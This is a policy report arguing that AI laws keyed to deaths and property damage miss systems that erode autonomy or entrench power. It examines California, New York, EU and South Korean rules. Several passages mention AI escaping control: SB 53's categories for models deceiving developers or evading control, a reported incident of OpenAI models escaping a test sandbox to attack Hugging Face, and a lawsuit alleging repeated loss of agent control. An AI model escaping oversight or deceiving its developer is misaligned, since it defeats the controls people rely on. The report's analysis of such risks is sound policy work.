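# Why physical-harm thresholds miss AI systems that erode autonomy and shift power

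## What a harm threshold is, and what autonomy and power mean here

Many laws and company policies on artificial intelligence (AI) reserve their strictest duties for systems that could cause a certain kind and level of harm, known as the harm threshold. Some rules use a physical-harm threshold, defined by deaths, injuries or, usually alongside them, property damage. California and New York do this for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Suppose a warehouse company installs software that logs workers' every step and pause, scores each shift and sends the scores to a manager who can dismiss people based on them. The software injures nobody, and the manager has dismissed nobody because the workers have learned what lowers their scores and avoid it. The system falls far below a physical-harm threshold. It still affects the workers, but that effect is hard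 to define in terms a law could use.

### Why rules have thresholds at all

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that developers bear the cost of preventive duties first and typically pass it on to consumers. Preventive rules also require lawmakers to predict a harm, and they can easily cover too much because AI has so many uses.

Public authorities also have too few staff to inspect every chatbot and shift-scheduling tool, so they need some way of choosing which to inspect. Private assessors may have the same problem. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a position paper from an employers' lobby that wants lighter duties, warns of bottlenecks at the bodies that assess products under the EU's AI Act because they lack capacity and skills.

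Deaths are an attractive unit for such a choice because different officials will usually count the same number. Other harms are much harder to measure consistently. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible. With psychological harm, heavy use and addiction can look alike, and the platforms under suspicion often hold the only data that could distinguish them. Physical harm is also hard or impossible to undo, which is a good reason to act before it happens.

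### The six parts of a threshold

Writing a threshold takes six decisions, and the number, if there is one, settles only part of the matter.

- The interest protected. Smuha (2021), in *Beyond the individual*, follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg and defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, including the breach of a right. On that definition nobody can measure harm before deciding which interests matter. Life and health are obvious candidates. Privacy, equal treatment and fair elections are also interests, and if a rule omits one of them, no amount of damage to it will ever count.
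- The severity required. A rule may set a single floor, such as death or serious injury, or grade effects in steps, as Canada's does for government systems.
- The unit counted, which may be the person, the incident or the system. Fifty injuries in one explosion and fifty spread over a year are the same number of injured people. Under a rule that requires fifty in a single incident, only the explosion qualifies.
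- The causal link. The system may have to produce the harm directly, or it may be enough that it contributed. Much depends on whether a human decision in between breaks the chain.
- The filters. A filter takes a system out of the strict category even though the rule lists its field of use. A law could name employment as a sensitive field and then release any tool that merely prepares a decision for a human manager.
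- Who decides. Somebody has to apply the other five parts to an actual product: its maker, its user, a regulator or a court. A company that classifies its own product has a reason to find it harmless.

The warehouse software could fall below a harm threshold at any of these points, and it matters which. The EU's AI Act has a high-risk category for AI systems that may seriously affect health, safety or fundamental rights, so it covers more than physical injury. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), an analysis by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that EU rules still focus on individual, measurable harm and are poorly suited to effects that build up across a population. The EU's product safety regulation, for example, includes mental health in its idea of safety, but according to Kommerskollegium it covers psychological risks in practice only when they are concrete, immediate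 and attributable. The regulation therefore protects a broad set of interests, but its narrow view of causation decides which risks it covers.

### Autonomy

Autonomy here means a person's ability to form their own judgements and act on them. Engineers use the word in a different sense, for machines that run without supervision. In an influential account, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz describes an autonomous person as "part author of his own life". Burra (2016), in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty*, sets out the three conditions Raz thinks such a life needs: certain mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

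The mental abilities are reasoning, planning and knowing one's own mind to some degree. Raz illustrates the range of options with two characters. The Man in the Pit can choose only among trivial things, and the Hounded Woman has to spend every thought on staying alive. Neither is autonomous, though neither need be physically injured. An adequate range includes large choices, such as a career or friends, and small ones, such as when to comb one's hair, with enough variety for people to use their various capacities. The range is inadequate if the need to protect the life one already has dictates every choice. If someone threatens to break a pianist's fingers, the pianist's options are inadequate, even though a decent life without the piano might be possible.

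Independence is the condition most relevant to software. On Raz's view, manipulating someone (roughly, steering their choice by working around their judgement) can invade their autonomy without removing any of their options. Coercion can also wrong someone even when the outcome matters little, because it treats them as someone who does not run their own life. Two people may face the same choices, one because of a storm and the other because somebody arranged it, and only the arrangement necessarily invades autonomy. A severity scale based only on outcomes would give both cases the same score.

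Testing the victim's mind would not help much either. In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall imagines a person with excellent psychological capacities whose surroundings are controlled by someone else to steer how they use those capacities. That person would pass any test of their reasoning but still not be living on their own terms.

Philosophers dispute parts of this. Raz holds that autonomy has value only in the pursuit of worthwhile things, a claim that *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* judges too strong. Wall's disagreement matters more for AI. Wall thinks that interference by other people, as opposed to natural obstacles, affects the value of our options less than philosophers commonly maintain. If Wall is right, there is less reason to single out manipulative design and more reason to ask how many good options a system leaves people, whoever or whatever removed the others. The warehouse workers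 have a complaint on either view, because they have few choices that matter during a shift and their employer arranged it that way.

### Domination

Domination means being subject to someone's unchecked power to interfere in one's life, whether or not they use it. The idea belongs to the republican tradition in political thought, which goes back to ancient Rome. Its standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave comes and goes freely, but only because the master allows it. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares this master to an employer who can legally fire people at will. Even if the employer is indulgent, the employee depends on that goodwill lasting.

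Isaiah Berlin compared freedom to a set of open doors. Pettit accepts the comparison but argues that freedom also requires that no doorkeeper could shut one. A doorkeeper who never shuts a door still has what Pettit calls standby control.

*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies an earlier three-part definition of Pettit's to AI. One party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, "with impunity and at will", in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. The phrase about impunity matters most. A manager who has to give reasons for a dismissal and defend them before a tribunal has power over the staff but cannot use it at will. So remedying domination requires a check on the power, not just a promise not to use it. In the warehouse, the relevant questions are whether workers can see and contest their scores, and whether anyone outside the company can overrule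 the manager.

Hamilton's own examples are advertising and social media algorithms. Someone shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window for fear that targeted advertisements will appear on a shared screen and spoil the surprise. Like the warehouse worker who skips a break, the shopper changes their behaviour before any interference has happened, though the stakes here are tiny.

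Hamilton considers a counterargument from Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram. An algorithm has no will, so it cannot be anybody's master, and replacing a moody official who has wide discretion with an algorithm may leave people less dominated than before. Hamilton replies that Sparks and Jayaram make this conditional on people being able to challenge the decisions, so that the algorithm does not simply carry out its makers' wishes. That seems right, and it helps show that the employer is the one who dominates workers in the warehouse. Before the software arrived, the employer could dismiss workers but could not see every pause they took. Now each pause is one more choice that depends on the employer's goodwill.

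A count of injuries misses this kind of power because it adds up events, and a relationship of power can last for years without producing one. Many thresholds also cover what a system could do, so a model that could help someone build a weapon may cross the line before anyone builds it. But even these thresholds miss the power of the kindly master. The expected injury is *p* × *s*, where *p* is the chance that the master interferes and *s* is the physical injury that would follow. If the master is certain never to act, *p* is zero. If the master is an employer who can do nothing worse than dismiss someone, *s* is zero, at least as a count of direct injuries. The expected injury is zero in both cases, although the slave and the employee are no less dependent.

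Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reject the idea that unused power makes people unfree. They defend the older view that only interference does, which Pettit suspects is attractive partly because it is easier to measure. Pettit's own version is hard to measure because the degree of domination varies with how readily the stronger party would intrude, how lasting its advantage is, whether it has used the power, how it could interfere and what it would lose by interfering. Instead of adding these up, Pettit proposes an "eyeball test": people are free if they can look one another in the eye with no good reason for fear or deference. This is an appealing picture of a free society, but it would need a great deal of work to become a legal test, since two inspectors could visit the same warehouse and disagree. Operationalising a concept means turning it into a test that different assessors can apply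 with similar results, which takes more than naming it. A threshold based on power alone would also cover too many organisations to help a regulator choose among them, because banks, landlords and telephone companies can all interfere in people's lives.

### Four ways to escape an injury count

Many small losses can add up. Suppose the software takes five minutes of rest a day from each of 10,000 workers. A rule that checks each worker for serious harm before adding up the losses will arrive at a total of zero, even though the workers together lose more than 800 hours a day. Private lawsuits are unlikely to fill the gap because each person's loss is too small to justify the cost of a challenge, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. Kommerskollegium also argues that small effects can add up in recommendation systems. One recommendation does no harm, but a million of them pushing a population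 towards the same behaviour may, though Kommerskollegium grants that researchers still dispute how large some of these effects are.

Other harms have no single event behind them, so a rule that depends on incidents misses them even if the loss is large. Smuha describes officials who decide welfare or tax-fraud cases with the help of an AI system. They may not know enough to question its output, and a backlog gives them a strong reason to accept it. Over time, nobody is really answerable for the legality of the decisions, though no particular decision marks the change. Many organisations may have contributed by then, which also weakens the causal link between any one of them and the harm.

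Harm thresholds miss power that is held but not used, for the reason already given. The warehouse with no dismissals is one example, and another would be an agency that stores records of a whole city's movements but has never searched them. Such restraint lasts only while the people who exercise it are in charge, and the records may still exist after they leave.

The hardest case is harm that comes about through the victim's own choices. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, imagines AI that acts in people's best interests and decides better than they do. People hand over one decision after another because it would be foolish not to, and they gradually lose the skill of deciding. Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone a court considers unable to make them. The scenario is a projection that rests on strong premises, including that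 nothing could compensate for a loss of autonomy. But because nobody in it is forced to hand over decisions, a causal test that stops at the last voluntary act would trace the harm no further than the person harmed.

Smuha gives a more ordinary example. People agree to give up their data for some convenience, and companies can then use what they learn from one person to target another who agreed to nothing. One can fairly object that those who did agree are doing what adults do whenever they delegate to doctors or accountants, and that their choice is good evidence that they benefit. Wall answers by distinguishing a life that someone once chose from a life in which they keep choosing. If autonomy means the latter, initial consent is not enough, and it matters whether people can still reverse the decision.

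Each of these four is a hypothesis about how rules work, which this report tests in nine cases from labour, privacy, civil liberties and frontier AI. A case counts against a hypothesis if the rule covers the system in another way, for example by listing a right, banning a practice outright or awarding damages without proof of injury. A case also counts against it if the harm leads to injuries soon enough for someone to count them. For example, warehouse workers who never dare to rest may start falling off ladders, and a physical-harm threshold would then detect the harm, though late.

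## California and New York: frontier AI laws that count deaths and property damage

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a frontier law. The California and New York laws require a large developer to write and publish its own safety framework and penalize it for breaking that framework, but they set no safety standard that a model has to meet. The framework has to address only "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term determines which dangers a developer must deal with.

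### The definition, clause by clause

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law as enacted. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The heavier duties and all the penalties apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These thresholds would almost certainly exclude the warehouse software, regardless of whether it does harm.

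A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that the company's development, storage, use or deployment of such a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. Because a contribution is enough, the definition still covers a case where a terrorist follows a model's advice and releases a poison. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count.

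The deaths or damage must also arise from "a single incident", and the model must be doing one of three things in that incident:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

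The definition excludes risks from information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of programs if the model did not materially contribute to that harm.

SB 53 has a separate threshold for reporting accidents, which it calls critical safety incidents. Three of the four categories require actual harm: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. One injured person is enough for the first two. The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.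 Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The amended text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk nearly word for word, including the federal exclusion. The two laws differ more in enforcement. New York gives developers 72 hours to report and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, while California caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

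New York's law originally used the term "critical harm", which according to Mondaq began at 100 people killed or seriously injured. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how "catastrophic risk" replaced it. California's bill also set its threshold at 100 until September 2025. The San Francisco Public Press reported that state Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that a hundred "seems like a lot". Wiener's communications director later explained that they "had to pick a number".

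Both states halved the casualty threshold and, in the same rounds of amendments, required more proof of harm before a company has to report an incident. California's July 2025 draft required companies to report thefts of model weights that could lead to safety risks, but the September version required a report only after an injury or death. New York's earlier bill covered events that gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, until California's wording replaced that language. An Assembly committee analysis also lists the exemption for lawful federal activity among the California bill's late changes.

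### A weapon and a mailbox

Suppose there are two frontier models, both from companies large enough to have the full set of duties under these laws. One gives a customer expert help with making and spreading a nerve agent. A government agency uses the other to read every message the country's citizens send and to sort those citizens by political reliability.

| Part of California's definition | Weapon model | Message-reading model |
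|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable and material risk | Yes, if tests show that its help is useful | Yes, since the customer has explained the purpose |
| Material contribution | Yes | Yes |
| Death or serious injury to more than 50 people | Yes, for example from a release in a crowded station | No, because reading a message injures nobody |
| More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | Possibly | Hardly, because the writers still have their messages |
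| A single incident | Yes, the release | Doubtful, because the reading goes on every day |
| Listed conduct | Yes, expert help with a weapon | No, because officials direct the model and it obeys |
| Exclusions | Only if the same help is available elsewhere | Excluded if the activity is lawful and federal |

The message-reading model first falls outside California's law at the words "death of, or serious injury to". Adding privacy to the list of interests wouldn't be enough to cover it. Suppose the legislature added "or grave interference with the privacy of more than 50 people". A lawyer could perhaps argue that the launch of the programme was a single incident, but the list of conduct would still exclude it. An agency that broke into phones to get the messages might be committing a cyberattack, but the list covers cyberattacks only when no human meaningfully oversees them. Illegal wiretapping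 isn't on the list. The words about evading control don't cover the model either, because it is dangerous when it does what its user wants.

The exclusion for lawful federal activity would remain even after all those repairs. It makes California's definition depend on federal surveillance law, so developers have less to assess when Congress allows an agency to read more. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over mass surveillance, covered in a later section, concerns this kind of contract.

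If the government acted on its lists and had hundreds of people arrested and beaten, there would be more than 50 serious injuries, and the model would have contributed to them. But the arrests might take years, and helping a government choose whom to arrest is not among the conduct the definition lists. The physical-harm threshold is therefore only one of the obstacles. The definition describes a sudden disaster caused by a weapon or an unsupervised machine, and a surveillance programme under firm human control doesn't fit that description, even when people get hurt.

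The same wording can miss dangers that lawmakers plainly had in mind. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state, because the duty applies when an incident kills, injures or causes catastrophic harm. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to bring out deception of the developer. The escape was therefore arguably reportable if the models deceived OpenAI while escaping.

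Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, reports that a month later OpenAI asked the state to go further and require monitoring of models during development for incidents such as breaking into computer systems or accessing confidential information. This would cover a cyberattack without casualties, but would not address a model whose authorised user is the one reading the confidential information.

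### What the EU names instead

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets out how developers who sign it should handle "systemic" risks from their models. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists the four named in the code's safety chapter: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; offensive cyber capabilities; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. California's list of conduct has close counterparts to all of these except manipulation, yet a model could manipulate millions of people without injuring anyone. Mass surveillance isn't among the four, so the message-reading model could come under EU oversight only by some other route.

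One candidate is the AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which triggers reporting duties. One of its four categories covers serious harm to a person's health, so a single victim can be enough. Another covers infringement of EU law obligations that protect fundamental rights. An agency that read everybody's messages without a legal basis would presumably breach such obligations, and nobody would have to show an injury. This definition would therefore cover the message-reading model, which California's excludes, unless a military or national-security exclusion applies.

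It is much less clear who would notice an infringement. Gomez and colleagues point out that before the rights category can work as a trigger, somebody has to map all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one and find signs of infringement that would appear in a developer's data. A developer might see millions of requests to summarise messages without knowing whether a court had authorised the search. "Serious harm to a person's health" has a similar problem, because developers have no agreed measure of seriousness.

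California's figures avoid that difficulty but can miss psychological harm. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented psychological harm, yet stays below both 50 casualties and $1 billion. They prefer the method of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which covers computer failures at financial firms. Its criteria include more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, disruption lasting over 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, and losses above €100,000. A bank can check these numbers, and none of them requires a casualty.

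### Ten incidents and a checklist

Gomez and colleagues wanted to know whether escalation criteria, the rules for deciding which incidents need a response from authorities, catch the incidents they should. They chose eight criteria from 27 candidates to build a checklist, using ideas from public health, finance and aviation.

An assessor using it first asks whether AI was a cause and whether the field is excluded. The assessor immediately escalates incidents involving help with mass-casualty weapons, theft of a model's weights or loss of control, without requiring proof of harm. For other incidents, the assessor groups those that share a root cause, rates their severity on a scale that ends at 5, and checks for spread across borders, irreversible damage and near misses. The result is "escalate", "alert" or "discard", depending on how much international response the incident needs.

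The researchers then applied the checklist to ten documented incidents. For each, they asked which criterion would have triggered a response, and on what evidence. They also varied details such as the number of countries affected or the data available, to see when the answer changed. Five incidents came out as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard". The checklist worked reliably for sudden, severe events with a clear role for AI, such as a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Anthropic's coding tool.

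It was harder to apply to harm that builds up. Users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The study also cites OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 people a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT. A single image or conversation might not rate as severe, and nobody can say whether the harm in a single conversation would have happened without the AI. The checklist caught both cases because it allowed assessors to group the images or conversations.

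Even then, the severity scale fitted badly. By its quantified descriptions, neither case reached level 4, the level for escalation, in any single category of harm. Each scored 3 in several categories, and the scale had no way to combine those scores. The paper nonetheless records both cases as escalations because of their combined severity. Those two statements are hard to reconcile, and it seems likely that the assessors relied partly on their own judgement.

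The assessors discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. They also discarded a case in which OpenAI allegedly failed to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting, because the chatbot was a possible source of warning rather than a cause. They excluded the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets because existing rules exempt military applications, regardless of how many people die.

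These findings don't show how often the actual laws fail, because the researchers tested the incidents against their own checklist and compared the EU and Californian rules by reading the texts. By their reading, both sets of rules mostly apply only after harm is confirmed, neither has a working method for adding up related incidents, and both treat harm as a distinct event. California's gap for stolen model weights is wider than the paper suggests. Gomez and colleagues quote the whistleblower section of SB 53, under which property damage is enough, but the section on reporting to the state requires death or bodily injury.

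The study's ten cases were hand-picked, so they can't yield an error rate, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some of them differently. The study is good evidence that rules of this design can miss small losses that add up and harms not caused by a single event. It provides little evidence about unused power, because none of the cases involves a government that holds everyone's messages but hasn't yet acted on them.

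Gomez and colleagues propose handling continuous harms the way banks handle fraud. A bank expects some losses, tracks them against a baseline and raises the alarm when they exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would first need common definitions and continuous monitoring, neither of which exists yet. This approach could work well for psychological harm, where a sudden rise would signal a problem. It would do much less about the message-reading model, which reads everything from its first day, so the harm is already part of the baseline and its rate never changes.

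### The case for counting deaths

The people who wrote these thresholds had good reasons to focus on mass deaths, which are easy to count consistently. Politicians of all parties also want to prevent them, including those that nerve agents could cause. California's governor had vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, but SB 53 passed the Assembly 57 to 7 and the Senate 29 to 8, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

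Broader definitions could also enable domination. A state office that decided which models weaken people's judgement would have power over what those models can tell millions of users, and could pressure a developer without issuing an order. A threshold based on deaths gives officials much less opportunity to do this.

Narrow duties also cost less and focus a safety team's attention on irreversible disasters. One of the legislature's stated aims was to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and Wiener called the bill "very light touch". The Public Press counted only five companies that the bill would cover. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a co-sponsor of the bill, described transparency requirements as "evidence-generating policy", meaning that a state that doesn't yet know what the harms will be can learn from the disclosures and regulate more precisely later.

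Deaths are easy to verify after they happen, but most of SB 53's duties concern deaths that haven't happened. A developer has to judge whether a future attack is foreseeable, whether its model's help is expert-level and whether that help would be a material contribution. These judgements need experiments and argument, as a test for manipulation would. Physical harm is therefore easier to verify than manipulation in incident reports, but the advantage is smaller in risk assessments.

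The argument about small companies is weaker, because the computing and revenue thresholds exempt them from the heavier duties no matter which harms the definition covers. If California added surveillance or manipulation to the definition, the same few companies would have to write longer frameworks, which might be a poor use of their time but wouldn't burden start-ups.

The remaining defence is that other laws protect rights, so a frontier law doesn't have to. Both statutes support this defence, since their duties add to those under other laws and leave existing rights and remedies intact. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that most state AI measures deal with bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and ZwillGen (2025) mentions others on companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions. If this division of labour works, it is unfair to criticise SB 53 for not covering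 surveillance.

### Which other laws reach the developer

However, the existence of other laws is not enough to support this defence. SB 53 binds the company that makes a model, and MultiState (2025) described it as a shift in regulatory focus from AI users to developers. Much of the law on rights binds parties other than the developer. For instance, the US Constitution's limits on searches apply to the government agency that reads the messages, but ordinarily not to the company that sold it the software.

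A state can sue an AI developer under general consumer and nuisance law. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance statutes but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered other people's computers, and that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on the claims, but the suit is the best evidence in defence of the harm thresholds, because California was able to sue without first showing 50 casualties.

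It would be harder to use against the company behind the message-reading model. If that company openly sells a surveillance tool to a government and the tool works as described, there may be no false assurance to sue over. Its work might be a public nuisance, but that would be a novel argument.

Developers can also be sued under product liability, the law on defective goods. The National Law Review describes a growing number of such cases over language models, including one alleging that ChatGPT enabled a murder-suicide. It also notes that developers may have a defence, because nobody can trace a particular answer to a particular piece of programming, so the usual tests for a defective design may not fit. Florida's suit against OpenAI alleges more than physical harm, claiming that ChatGPT contributed to public humiliation and to users' loss of critical thinking skills, according to The Next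 Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. The alleged loss of critical thinking skills is about autonomy in the sense used here, but the complaint also cites deaths, and it's uncertain whether a court would award anything for that loss alone.

California also requires developers of generative AI to disclose information about their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that Elon Musk's xAI sued in federal court to block that law, arguing that it unconstitutionally destroys trade secrets. Even if the law survives, a list of training data reveals little about how customers use the finished model.

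The developer won the closest real case to the message-reading model. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government suppresses, sued the technology company Cisco. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*, twelve Chinese nationals and one US citizen accused Cisco of helping to create China's "Golden Shield" surveillance system, which they said officials used to identify, arrest and torture believers. The US Supreme Court ruled for Cisco by six votes to three in June 2026. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the Court ruled that courts cannot create new grounds for suing under the Alien Tort Statute, a law that foreigners had used to bring human-rights claims, and that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not make anyone liable for aiding and abetting.

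A critic at the Council on Foreign Relations, who had supported the plaintiffs in a brief to the Court, argues that the justices could have sent the case back to lower courts to examine the evidence. The decision concerns two federal statutes and abuses committed abroad. Congress could still give such plaintiffs a claim, and state law may offer others. But these plaintiffs alleged torture, which any physical-harm threshold would count, and neither statute gave them a claim against the company they said had built the system.

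## South Korea: the legal category of "high-impact AI"

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, applies its stricter duties to "high-impact AI". The definition includes basic rights as well as life and physical safety, and the Act sets no minimum number of deaths or injuries. The Korean definition should therefore cover much of what California's leaves out. US federal policy also uses the term "high-impact AI", but for a different category.

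CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published an English translation of South Korea's AI law, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). Under the Act, an AI system is high-impact if it could significantly affect "human life, safety, or fundamental rights" and is used in one of eleven listed areas. The Korean text joins life, safety and rights with a word that usually means "and", but "or" is the sensible reading because the list includes hiring software, which could hardly ever endanger all three.

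### Six areas about bodies and four about rights

| Area | What the entry covers | Mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | Supply of energy | Bodily safety |
| Drinking water | Production processes | Bodily safety |
| Health care | The system for providing and using health services | Bodily safety |
| Medical devices | Development and use, including digital devices | Bodily safety |
| Nuclear power | Safe running of materials and facilities | Bodily safety |
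| Transport | Main operation of vehicles, facilities and networks | Bodily safety |
| Biometric policing | Analysis of faces, fingerprints and similar data for criminal investigations or arrests | Rights |
| Hiring and loans | Judgements with a significant effect on a person's rights and obligations, "such as" these two | Rights |
| Public services | Official decisions that affect the public, such as who qualifies for a service | Rights |
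| Schools | Assessment of pupils, from early childhood to secondary school | Rights |
| Areas added by decree | Other uses with a significant effect on life, physical safety and basic rights | Either |

The sorting is rough, because software that decides which patient gets a hospital bed affects both the patient's health and their right to equal treatment. Still, four of the ten named areas have little to do with injury, and no physical-harm threshold would include them.

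The entries on rights are narrower than they look. The one on policing covers only the use of biometric data (physical or behavioural features that can identify a person) in investigations and arrests. *Research on AI Policy and Issues in key Areas in South Korea* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes police projects for crime prediction, real-time analysis of behaviour and automated tracking. The policing entry covers a tool that tracks a suspect by face, but not one that predicts which street will have burglaries without using biometric data. Sending a patrol to that street is not obviously a decision about a public service, so the prediction tool could also fall outside the entry on public services.

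None of the areas listed in the Act covers a chatbot that people consult before every decision, even if they slowly lose the habit of deciding for themselves. The joint ministries' *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026), a set of national AI ethics principles, lists excessive dependence on AI and the weakening of human autonomy among its concerns. But the Act's definition of high-impact AI does not include autonomy as a separate item, and a chatbot used outside the listed areas does not qualify, whatever its effect on basic rights.

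### How a company classifies its own system

A system is high-impact only if it has a listed use and its effect is significant. Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at Hwawoo, explains the test in a column published by Jeong (2026), *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*. Under the science ministry's guideline, significance depends on how far a risk extends, how severe it is, how often it arises, what happens if the system malfunctions, and how much people actually intervene. Software that corrects spelling in job applications and software that ranks the applicants are both used in hiring, but only the ranking software effectively decides who is rejected.

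Lee Geun-woo warns companies not to rely on the defence that a person makes the final decision. If staff just copy the AI's ranking, a human name on the approval form will hardly make the AI's effect insignificant, and a process that offers only an approve button creates a record of how little the person did. This approach is better than exempting every tool that leaves the final step to a human, but it requires someone to find out what that human actually does.

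The company is the first to decide whether its AI is high-impact. The Act requires it to check before launch, and Lee Geun-woo advises keeping written reasons even if the company concludes that its AI is not high-impact. A company that is unsure can ask the ministry but doesn't have to.

If a system counts as high-impact, the company must run a risk-management plan, prepare explanations of the system's results, protect users, have people oversee the system and keep records. It must also tell users in advance that the product or service relies on high-impact AI. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*, the company only has to "endeavor" to assess the effects on basic rights, though public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way.

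### The lender that provides loans

All these duties fall on "AI business operators", which the Act defines by what they provide. They are either developers, which make and provide AI, or businesses that use AI provided by a developer to offer AI products or services.

Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, described a problem with this wording at a seminar in Seoul on 16 November 2026, as Kim (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가*. Suppose a financial company screens loan applications with AI that it built and uses only internally. The company could argue that it provides loans rather than AI, and so is neither kind of operator. In that case it would not have to tell applicants that AI had screened them.

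Kang argues that applicants need to know about the AI before they can challenge the result or ask for redress. Kang also says the wording could be read as exempting in-house AI and needs clarifying.

Like the duty to give notice, the duty to check whether a system is high-impact falls on operators. A lender that considers itself something other than an operator would therefore have no duty to carry out the check or record its reasons, even though loan screening is on the list and may have a large effect on applicants.

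There are good arguments against the lender's interpretation. The duty to give notice applies to services that use high-impact AI, and a loan decided by AI is arguably such a service. It would also be odd to list loan screening and then leave out the companies that do most of it. The Ministry of Science and ICT's guideline on operators' duties, *고영향 인공지능 사업자 책무 가이드라인*, also supports a broader reading. It says that businesses that only operate a system they bought still need a risk-management plan. It also expects them to let users object to an AI decision, for example by having a human expert reconsider it, which makes most sense if "users" include the people the AI judges.

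But the guideline is not binding, and the Act distinguishes users from "affected persons". A user is someone to whom a business provides an AI product or service, while an affected person is someone whose life, physical safety or basic rights are significantly affected by that product or service. The notice goes to users, so a court could conclude that the legislature deliberately chose to inform only users.

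Applicants have some protection under another law, the Personal Information Protection Act. Chang and colleagues note that it lets people refuse, or demand an explanation of, a fully automated decision that significantly affects their rights or obligations. This right applies whether or not anyone has provided AI, but it covers only fully automated decisions, so a lender whose staff take part in each decision may avoid it. The two laws therefore leave a gap for a lender that builds its own AI and has an employee approve the results.

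### The employer that scores its staff

The warehouse company could make the lender's argument more confidently, because a lender sells the applicant a service, while the warehouse company sells its workers nothing. If it wrote the scoring software, it could say that it provides AI to nobody and that the workers are at most affected persons. If it bought the software, the vendor would be an operator with its own duties. But the vendor's user might be the warehouse company, and notifying the company would not inform the workers.

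It is also uncertain whether scoring staff is a listed use. Kang said it is unclear how to judge personnel work other than hiring, and raised the same question about setting insurance premiums and automated investing. Lee Geun-woo is more confident that the Act could cover such work. The entry gives hiring and loans only as examples, so staff evaluation and promotion may also fall under it if AI influences decisions about people's rights and obligations.

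Lee Geun-woo's interpretation fits the wording better, since dismissal affects a person's rights at least as much as a failed application. But some legislators evidently don't want to rely on it. Ahn (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지*, reports a bill from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party and ten other legislators. The bill would add to the high-impact category AI that significantly affects decisions on job placement, task allocation or personnel management for employees and others who provide labour. The stated reasons include fear of excessive control over workers.

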